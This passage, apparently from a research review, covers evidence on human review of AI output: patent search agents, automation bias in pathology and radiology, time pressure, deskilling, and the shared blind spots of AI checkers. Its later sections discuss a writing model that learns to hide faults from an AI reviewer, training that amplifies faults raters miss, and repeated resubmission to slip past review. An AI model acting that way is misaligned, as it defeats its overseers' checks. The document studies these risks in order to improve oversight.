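Wang and colleagues also tested search methods without an agent, and the results give some idea of how much the technology has improved since the student experiment. A standard formula that ranks patents by shared words placed 24 percent of the patents cited by examiners in its first 100 results. The best method for comparing meaning, built specifically for patents, placed 46 percent in its first 100. Claude Opus 5 also reached 46 percent when the researchers counted only the first 100 patents in its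 search.

Searching by meaning therefore works much better on average than matching words, which weakens the case for applying the students' result directly to current tools. That result could still apply, because more than half of the cited patents were still missing from the first 100 results, and the benchmark doesn't show whether those were the ones with unusual wording. A fixed ranking formula is also a poor stand-in for a skilled examiner, who can try new keywords after each failure.

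How the searcher uses the tools seems to matter about as much as the tools themselves. With only keyword search, PatEx-Agent still found 25 percent of the examiners' patents, while the untrained version of the same model found 23 percent with all three search methods. The training had taught the model to choose and revise its queries better. Expert advice had a loosely similar effect on the students, although a language model learning from recorded searches is quite different from a person learning a technical field.

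Better search results also don't guarantee better use of them. When the researchers gave the untrained model a stronger tool for searching by meaning, the share of documents it found rose from 23.2 to 24.6 percent, but the share it used as grounds fell from 12.0 to 11.6 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a stronger tool may return more documents that look alike, making it harder to pick the right one.

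An earlier benchmark, *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), largely removed the search problem by giving models the documents directly. It used the records of 480 patents and asked models to write office actions. GPT-5-mini reached the examiner's decision 51.4 percent of the time without prior art and 50.0 percent of the time with the references that the examiner and the applicant had cited. The references did help it identify the correct legal grounds, raising precision from 45 to 49 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that precision rose from 47 to 56 percent, but agreement on the decision fell from 50.0 to 46.4 percent.

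These are older and mostly smaller models, and the benchmark includes later rounds of examination, so the gap between 50 and 87 percent does not measure progress. But the result suggests that even with the right document, someone still has to work out what it discloses and whether that is enough to defeat the claim.

### No study yet of examiners' errors

There appears to be no causal study of whether AI search changes how often professional examiners wrongly grant or refuse patents. The student experiment made a proper comparison but did not include professionals, and the benchmarks test agents working alone. Frakes and Wasserman studied professionals and found that promotions do less harm when a European search report may be available, but other human examiners did those searches.

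Such a study should be feasible. According to the USPTO announcement, the office records each use of Similarity Search in the application's search history, so researchers could see which examiners used it and when. Simply comparing applications with and without an AI search would be misleading, because examiners may turn to the tool when a case is difficult or their first search has failed. The office would instead need to offer the tool on a random selection of applications and allow both groups the same hours per application, so that a change in quotas did not obscure the tool's effect.

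The office's existing quality checks would not be enough to judge the results. GAO found that supervisors don't have to review a random sample of an examiner's work and can leave some errors out of the examiner's evaluation. A separate team would have to check the decisions without knowing which examiners had used the tool, and search for missed prior art without relying on the same tool.

According to the office's own figures, 84 percent of patents in fiscal 2023 met all four main legal requirements, so 16 percent failed at least one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 16 to 14 percent, the team would need to check about 5,000 patents from each group. That is a lot of work, but the office grants about 365,000 patents a year. The team should also check a sample of refused applications, in case the tool simply leads examiners to reject more applications regardless of merit.

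## Does AI advice make reviewers miss errors, and does time pressure make that worse?

Search tools leave the decision to the reviewer, but many AI tools suggest one, such as a diagnosis or an approval. A suggestion can prevent a mistake the reviewer would otherwise have made, but it can also cause one if it is wrong. Most of the good experiments on this come from medicine rather than patent offices.

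### Measuring automation bias

How often people agree with the AI is the simplest measure of reliance but a weak one, because a doctor who agrees with a good system may have reached the same answers alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

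Even counting people's mistakes only on the cases the AI got wrong can overstate the AI's effect, because those cases may be hard for everyone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, measures over-reliance this way, so even its control group, which saw no AI suggestions, has an "over-reliance" rate. People who saw suggestions made more mistakes on the same questions, and only those extra mistakes can be an effect of the AI.

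In a stricter method, each person judges the same case twice, first alone and then with the AI's advice. Researchers count how often someone who was right at first switches to the AI's wrong answer. Medical researchers call these switches negative consultations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review that found rates of 6 to 11 percent across several medical fields.

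These percentages sound low partly because of what researchers divide by. A harmful switch is possible only when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, so

harmful switches per case = share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong × chance of switching in those cases.

For example, if a quarter of the cases meet both conditions, a rate of 7 percent means that people gave up a correct answer in 28 percent of those cases. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer harmful switches, even if its users are just as ready to follow it.

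Anchoring is a related effect, in which a person's estimate moves towards a suggested number. The usual measure is the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the sample needs at least 25 percent to qualify for a test, this shift changes the decision. A move from 40 to 50 percent after advice of 60 has the same weight but doesn't change the decision, because both estimates are above 25 percent. Anchoring isn't always a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible.

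### An experiment with pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues measured both effects in 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Of these 28 participants, 15 had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a task they do in their jobs. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

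The participants first worked alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round they had 10 seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the others. The AI was a working system, trained on only one of the three collections the images came from. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

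| | Without time limit | 10 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved the estimates on average, and hurried experts with the AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the experts always did the AI round second.

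The results look worse at the 25 percent cutoff, which decides whether a sample is fit for the test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, the expert moved their estimate across the cutoff to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 percent of all AI-assisted judgements. These switches did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates were closer to the truth on average.

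Some of the 38 switches would probably have happened anyway. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who sees a borderline image twice may give estimates on different sides of the threshold even without advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't show how often this happens.

There were 19 harmful switches both with and without time pressure. With so few cases, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, because the overturned estimates were 8.4 points further from the truth. But that difference is based on the same small number of cases, and the errors varied widely. A rough 95 percent interval runs from −4 to +21 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

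There is better evidence that hurried experts moved closer to the AI's estimates. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. This measure counts any change of estimate as some reliance, even a change away from the advice, so it could rise just because hurried estimates are more erratic. But a separate regression, less open to this problem, gave a similar result. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

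The experts could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. The real difference is probably smaller, because an expert whose first estimate was badly off would tend to move towards the truth on a second look, and so towards an accurate AI estimate, even without seeing it.

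### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how written AI advice affected the diagnoses of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as well as their usual references. Half of the doctors got the model's real recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

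Doctors given AI advice with no inserted errors scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, this difference was 18.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of 10.0 to 26.6.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed advice affected only those three, it lowered accuracy on them by about 29 points, or 37 after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

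The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the other group. The doctors also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we can't tell whether they gave up correct answers or never formed their own. The trial does show that a 20-hour course is not enough to make doctors reliably catch most such errors. Every participant took the course, so we can't tell whether it helped.

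Earlier experiments with medical images found the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Here too, these gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

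Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians with their own unaided baseline and found that predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy to 61.7 percent, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. When the clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's reasoning, their accuracy was 63.9 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### When correct advice outweighs wrong advice

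*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong support made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 percent or less.

The benefit of AI in colonoscopy is easier to interpret. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 percent of patients, compared with 36.7 percent without it.

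However, giving doctors a capable system doesn't always help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The physicians may have relied on it too little. A later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement.

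Suppose the advice is correct in a share q of cases, where it raises a reviewer's accuracy by b points, and lowers accuracy by h points in the rest. The advice improves accuracy overall if

q > h / (b + h).

If correct advice raises reviewers' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, the AI has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to improve accuracy on average. Many current systems would be right that often on routine work. But average accuracy is not the only thing that matters to an organisation that uses people to catch an AI system's rare failures. Advice that is right 99 percent of the time could raise average accuracy and still persuade reviewers to accept faulty work in the few cases where doing so does the most damage.

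The experiments probably don't show how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the advice was wrong in half the cases for one group, and in Dratsch's study it was wrong for 30 percent of the later mammograms. People who notice so many errors should become suspicious. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people who see few errors from a reliable system might follow a larger share of its wrong advice, though this is an inference.

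*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a language model. It compared the clinical notes of doctors whose consultations had chatbot support with those of doctors who had none. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, a comparison of general patterns could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed bad advice, which are the cases that matter for automation bias.

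### Why studies of time pressure disagree

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study by Rice and colleagues that found more dependence under time pressure, and another by Rieger and Manzey that found less. According to the editorial published with Jabbour's study, the time pressures clinicians face were likely to compound errors from automation bias.

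One reason is that using advice also takes time. A reviewer can take in a single number or a highlighted spot almost instantly, so accepting it is the fastest way to finish. A page of reasoning may take longer to read than the reviewer has, so ignoring it may be faster. We therefore expect time pressure to make reviewers depend more on short verdicts and less on long explanations. This is a hypothesis, because no study described here varies both the length of the advice and the deadline.

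According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A tighter deadline should therefore matter more in tasks where checking takes longer.

Three recent experiments show how much the tasks and deadlines differ.

| Study | Participants | Task | Shorter and longer time | Effect of shorter time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals | Estimating tumour cells | 10 seconds per image, or no limit | Estimates moved closer to the AI's, with no more harmful switches |
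| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 laypeople | Logic puzzles | 20 minutes with timers on screen, or without time pressure | More over-reliance when the advice came first |
| Zhi and colleagues | 393 people | Essay based on conflicting documents | 10 or 30 minutes | Early access to a language model helped instead of harming |

In the experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants played doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens. They could work out the right medicine by logic from each alien's symptoms and its own treatment rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation before answering, some only after giving a first answer, and others got a mixture or no advice. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were quicker and over-relied on it more than the other groups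 did. Without time pressure, the groups did not differ in this way.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, which switched time pressure on and off in five-minute blocks for 159 people, had mixed results. People who started without a timer changed their behaviour when one appeared, but once people had worked under pressure, they behaved much the same after the timer was removed. If reviewers also keep the habits they form in a rush, a study that compares each reviewer's busy and quiet weeks could underestimate the effect of pressure. However, the blocks were only minutes apart, so the habits may not last.

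In both experiments, people who over-relied on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. In the larger experiment, only participants who didn't over-rely were more accurate with help than either unaided people or the AI alone. Two small studies of time pressure could therefore disagree because one recruited more people who tend to accept advice.

Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Time pressure sometimes raised their reliance on the advice and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. This may be because a rushed first answer leaves people less confident and more open to correction, while a rush at the end leaves them no time to consider the advice. In a different task, Rastogi and colleagues found that extra time reduced anchoring and let people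 use more of their own knowledge.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, measured the quality of people's work rather than their agreement with an AI. Participants read documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay recommending a decision. Some had a language model from the start, either throughout or for the first third of the time. Others began alone and had the model only for the last third or not at all. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents.

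The likely explanation is that the model did reading that people couldn't have finished in 10 minutes but could have done better themselves in 30. Relying more on the model under time pressure is therefore not always a mistake, because the alternative may be a hasty judgement without help.

The extra 20 minutes made little difference to people who had the model from the start, but greatly improved the work of those who began alone. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly varied between the groups, so they don't seem to have noticed the effect. If Zhi and colleagues' result carries over to review, extra hours like those the patent office gave examiners in 2010 might do less for a reviewer who starts from an AI verdict. But the participants were writing essays, not checking someone else's work, and the experiment did not control whether the model's advice was right.

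Researchers sometimes treat the effect of time pressure as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of their work people hand over to AI, and tests it on programmers given one hour or four hours to build a web application. It cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance, and treats a higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure works. This is a reasonable way to check a new measure, but because it assumes that pressure increases reliance, a higher score isn't independent evidence that it does.

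None of these deadlines closely resembles a patent examiner's quota. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. Like an examiner with a quota, a pathologist with a full caseload can take time from one case and spend it on another, which a fixed timer prevents. The timer experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm to the hardest cases, though they may also understate the harm of a constantly full caseload.

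### Does unaided skill fade?

People who use AI every day may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to find adenomas in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres adopted it. The 19 doctors had been in practice for nearly 28 years on average.

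| Colonoscopies | Patients | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the decline. If AI caused it, randomised trials may exaggerate how much AI helps, because doctors in the unaided groups may have become worse at detection after using AI elsewhere. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

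The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time per patient. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of working faster.

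Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. A change of habit seems more likely, such as waiting for the software to highlight a spot even when it is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, which fits this explanation. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would do the same harm until someone corrected it.

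The detailed results give more reasons for caution. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. This could be because groups that do unusually well by chance in one period often do less well in the next, but that doesn't readily explain why detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, so any harm was mainly to the detection of less serious growths.

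van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter, proposed that the doctors had reallocated their skills. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They argued that this is dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

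By contrast, a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors who improved while using AI, especially those who already found many adenomas, kept their higher detection rates in colonoscopies without it. But Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients when working without AI and only 0.7 percent when using it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

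Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors probably didn't need AI to see them, and the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. Such differences seem a more likely explanation than distraction, but they also weaken the study's finding that skills did not decline. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether unaided skill fades.

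If reviewers' skill does fade, counting harmful switches could hide the decline. A reviewer who is right less often when working alone has fewer correct judgements to give up, so the rate of harmful switches can fall as the reviewer gets worse. An organisation would also need to track how well its reviewers do without AI.

### Professionals and volunteers

Most of the evidence on wrong AI advice comes from trained clinicians, including pathologists and radiologists, as does the evidence on fading skill. The evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance comes mainly from laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake.

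*AI Knows Best?* compared professional tutors with people paid to take part through the website Prolific. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors made mistakes on 66 percent of questions and the Prolific participants on 76 percent. The groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions. Studies of Prolific participants may therefore exaggerate how often professionals follow bad advice.

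More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. Across four bands based on years of experience, each step up was associated with 0.06 less reliance, about as much as the 10-second limit added. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, and people with long careers may differ from newcomers in other ways. Pathologists who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt sure of their AI-assisted estimates had relied on it more.

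Only one of the three time-pressure experiments in the table tested people on the kind of work they do in their jobs. It gave pathology professionals a 10-second limit, which is far shorter than the hours a patent examiner has.

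## What changes when the work under review was written by AI?

Patent examiners review work by people, and in most of the medical experiments the AI gave an opinion about a patient. When an AI system writes the work under review instead, any AI tool that helps the reviewer may share that system's weaknesses.

### How an AI output differs from a patent application

The most obvious difference is volume. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. The US patent office receives about that many applications every ten weeks. However, people wrote some of the code changes, and many are probably much shorter than a patent application.

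AI output also gives fewer outward signs of poor work. An examiner can treat a muddled application as a warning, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Similarly, a code change can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at 14,446 AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Stronger tests rejected 18.6 percent of them.

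Another version costs an AI system almost nothing, so it can keep resubmitting rejected work. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a faulty item with probability m, and the system submits up to n faulty versions, the chance that one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If an AI submits five faulty versions of its work, a reviewer who misses 10 percent of faults would accept at least one of them 41 percent of the time, assuming each review is independent. The real figure should be lower if the versions share a fault, because a reviewer who has found it once will look for it again. Patent applicants can also refile, but they pay a fee each time.

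Applicants and their attorneys also gain from passing review, so reviewers have always dealt with authors who want to persuade them. With AI, developers now use reviewers' verdicts to train the author. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a model to produce more of what human raters score highly. If the raters consistently miss one kind of fault, training can make that fault more common without anyone intending it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that training hard against flawed human judgement could produce dangerous behaviour.

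OpenAI watches for a version of this problem because the same underlying model writes and reviews its code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors altered the code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But the reviewer would not comment on a fault that the writing model had learned to hide, so the fault would not show up in either figure.

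Later checks are sometimes better for AI output than for patents. Hardly any patents reach a trial, whereas a programmer can run a code change straight away. But stronger tests can be unfair. Shen and colleagues studied 55 wrong patches closely and judged that, for 32 of them, the failing test checked something the original request might not require. An AI summary of a long document may get no later check, because it has no equivalent of the rival company that pays lawyers to attack a patent.

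### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Two systems have correlated errors if they tend to fail on the same items. Suppose that two AI systems judge the same false statements, and that one wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the other a share p₂. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of overlap. For example, take 1,000 false statements and two systems that accept 10 percent and 5 percent of them. If their errors are independent, both systems accept only 5 statements. If the better system fails only where the other one does, both accept 50. With a correlation of 0.26, they both accept about 22.

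The researchers measured that correlation between models from different families. The correlation within a family was higher, at 0.36, but using a checker from another developer caught barely any more mistakes. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent under one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent under another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, largely because some models were much more accurate than others, so choosing an accurate checker matters more than choosing one from a different company.

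Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same fixed set of simple factual claims. They point out that errors may overlap more when one model reviews another's writing. They also propose a check that needs no answer key, in which both models are asked about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses cases where both confidently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one.

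More accurate models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random. Some of that agreement may come from tempting wrong answers that would fool people too. However, more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model reviewing their work may catch a smaller share of them.

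The tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggest what a shared blind spot looks like. An AI reviewer found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, each time it ran. For bugs that only someone who knew the particular business would recognise, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate or similar value between known points. All five AI reviews commented on how the data was sorted but approved the function. Each experiment used only five functions, so the rates mean little, but the example is plausible. If the code doesn't state which method the business needs, a second AI system has no more information about it than the first.

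Some errors that AI judges appear to share may be problems with the human ratings they are compared against. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge disagreed with human raters in the same places. The data could not show whether the cause was shared training, unstated marking conventions, or disagreement among the raters.

Human reviewers seem to overlap much less in their criticisms than AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The overlap was 21 percent between pairs of AI reviewers and 3 percent between pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised. One AI reviewer therefore adds new points to a human panel, but a second adds fewer. Overlap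 isn't always bad, since two good reviewers should both notice a paper's main flaw.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

People can add most where the AI is likely to be wrong, if someone can identify those cases in advance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied three reference answers for each sentence.

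The researchers built an AI rater that split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI rater was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences. Online workers recruited through Prolific were right 75.1 percent of the time individually, and 80.6 percent when the researchers took a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI scored 60.5 percent and the workers' majority vote scored 71.3 percent. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised the total to 89.3 percent. The gain is

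share sent to people × difference in accuracy = 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so it may work slightly less well on new ones. The more important limit is that the AI also makes mistakes when it is confident. Its accuracy implies about 236 mistakes, roughly 111 of them among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were among sentences that no person would see, so better human review of the uncertain ones could not remove them. If training had left the AI with a systematic false belief, it would probably be confident about that too.

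### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people rate the 280 sentences, even though it rated them less accurately than people did. They divided online workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The table shows the percentage of individual ratings that were correct in three of the groups.

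| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The 45 percent figure is unpublished but can be calculated from the other two in its row. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so their overall gain was small and not statistically significant. Workers who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

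One likely reason is that the AI often goes wrong after gathering evidence, when it draws a conclusion. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could be accurate and useful even if the AI's conclusion was wrong. Workers who see only the quotations have to decide what they prove, but workers who also see the AI's verdict and argument can skip that step. On these sentences, the verdict was wrong about 40 percent of the time.

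Workers who saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, even though the score never exceeded 62 percent on these sentences. Perhaps they took any number as a sign of careful measurement. Workers who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study doesn't establish that showing a verdict alone is safe.

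Workers don't seem to have over-relied on the help to save time, because every kind of help made them slower. A bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance. However, workers were told to put quality before quantity, so the experiment can't show what they would have done under time pressure.

The result for quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. Of the nine kinds of help, only quotations showed a significant overall improvement (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly one in five.

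Another group saw two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people working alone, perhaps because they had so much to read. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found opposing arguments slightly more helpful. They gave 192 online workers hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The workers knew the model was usually right. Reading its arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall.

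With the model's help, the workers in that study improved from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent, the same as the model alone, if they had accepted all its answers. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that evidence may help less when people already know the AI's answer, since they may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

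### The benefit fades with practice

Jain and colleagues ran a larger follow-up, using majority votes, to measure how quotations affected the whole process. Total accuracy reached 91.3 percent when the 280 uncertain sentences went to people who had search results and quotations, compared with 89.3 percent when they went to people without them. But the follow-up was open to workers from all the earlier experiments, and the 89.3 percent came from the first round, when fewer of them had practised.

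A third round showed how much practice mattered. Unaided workers now got 74.1 percent of the uncertain sentences right individually, up from 67.3 percent and close to the 75.1 percent that workers with quotations had scored in the follow-up. Total accuracy was 90.3 percent with unaided workers and 90.5 percent with quotations, so the benefit of quotations had practically vanished. Workers who saw the full output, including the verdict and confidence, now did worse than unaided workers, at 70.0 percent. Jain and colleagues accept that practice may have raised the 91.3 percent figure.

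Routing by confidence still raised accuracy in the third round, so the case for it is stronger than the case for showing evidence. The workers in all these experiments had passed a general competence filter but had no special skill in fact-checking. Professional reviewers have far more practice, so quotations might help them even less.

Evidence may stay useful for longer in tasks that take more time. The workers spent about four minutes on each sentence and could repeat most of the AI's search themselves. A patent examiner's search takes hours, and the results from European search reports suggest that even experienced examiners may benefit from a search done by someone else.

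### Faster checking, fewer errors caught

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, also compared evidence with explanations and recorded how long people took. They recruited 162 Prolific participants to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30 percent of the answers wrong and edited the wrong ones to look as specific as the right ones.

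One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation. The last column follows from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, because

share of wrong answers caught = (0.3 + accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

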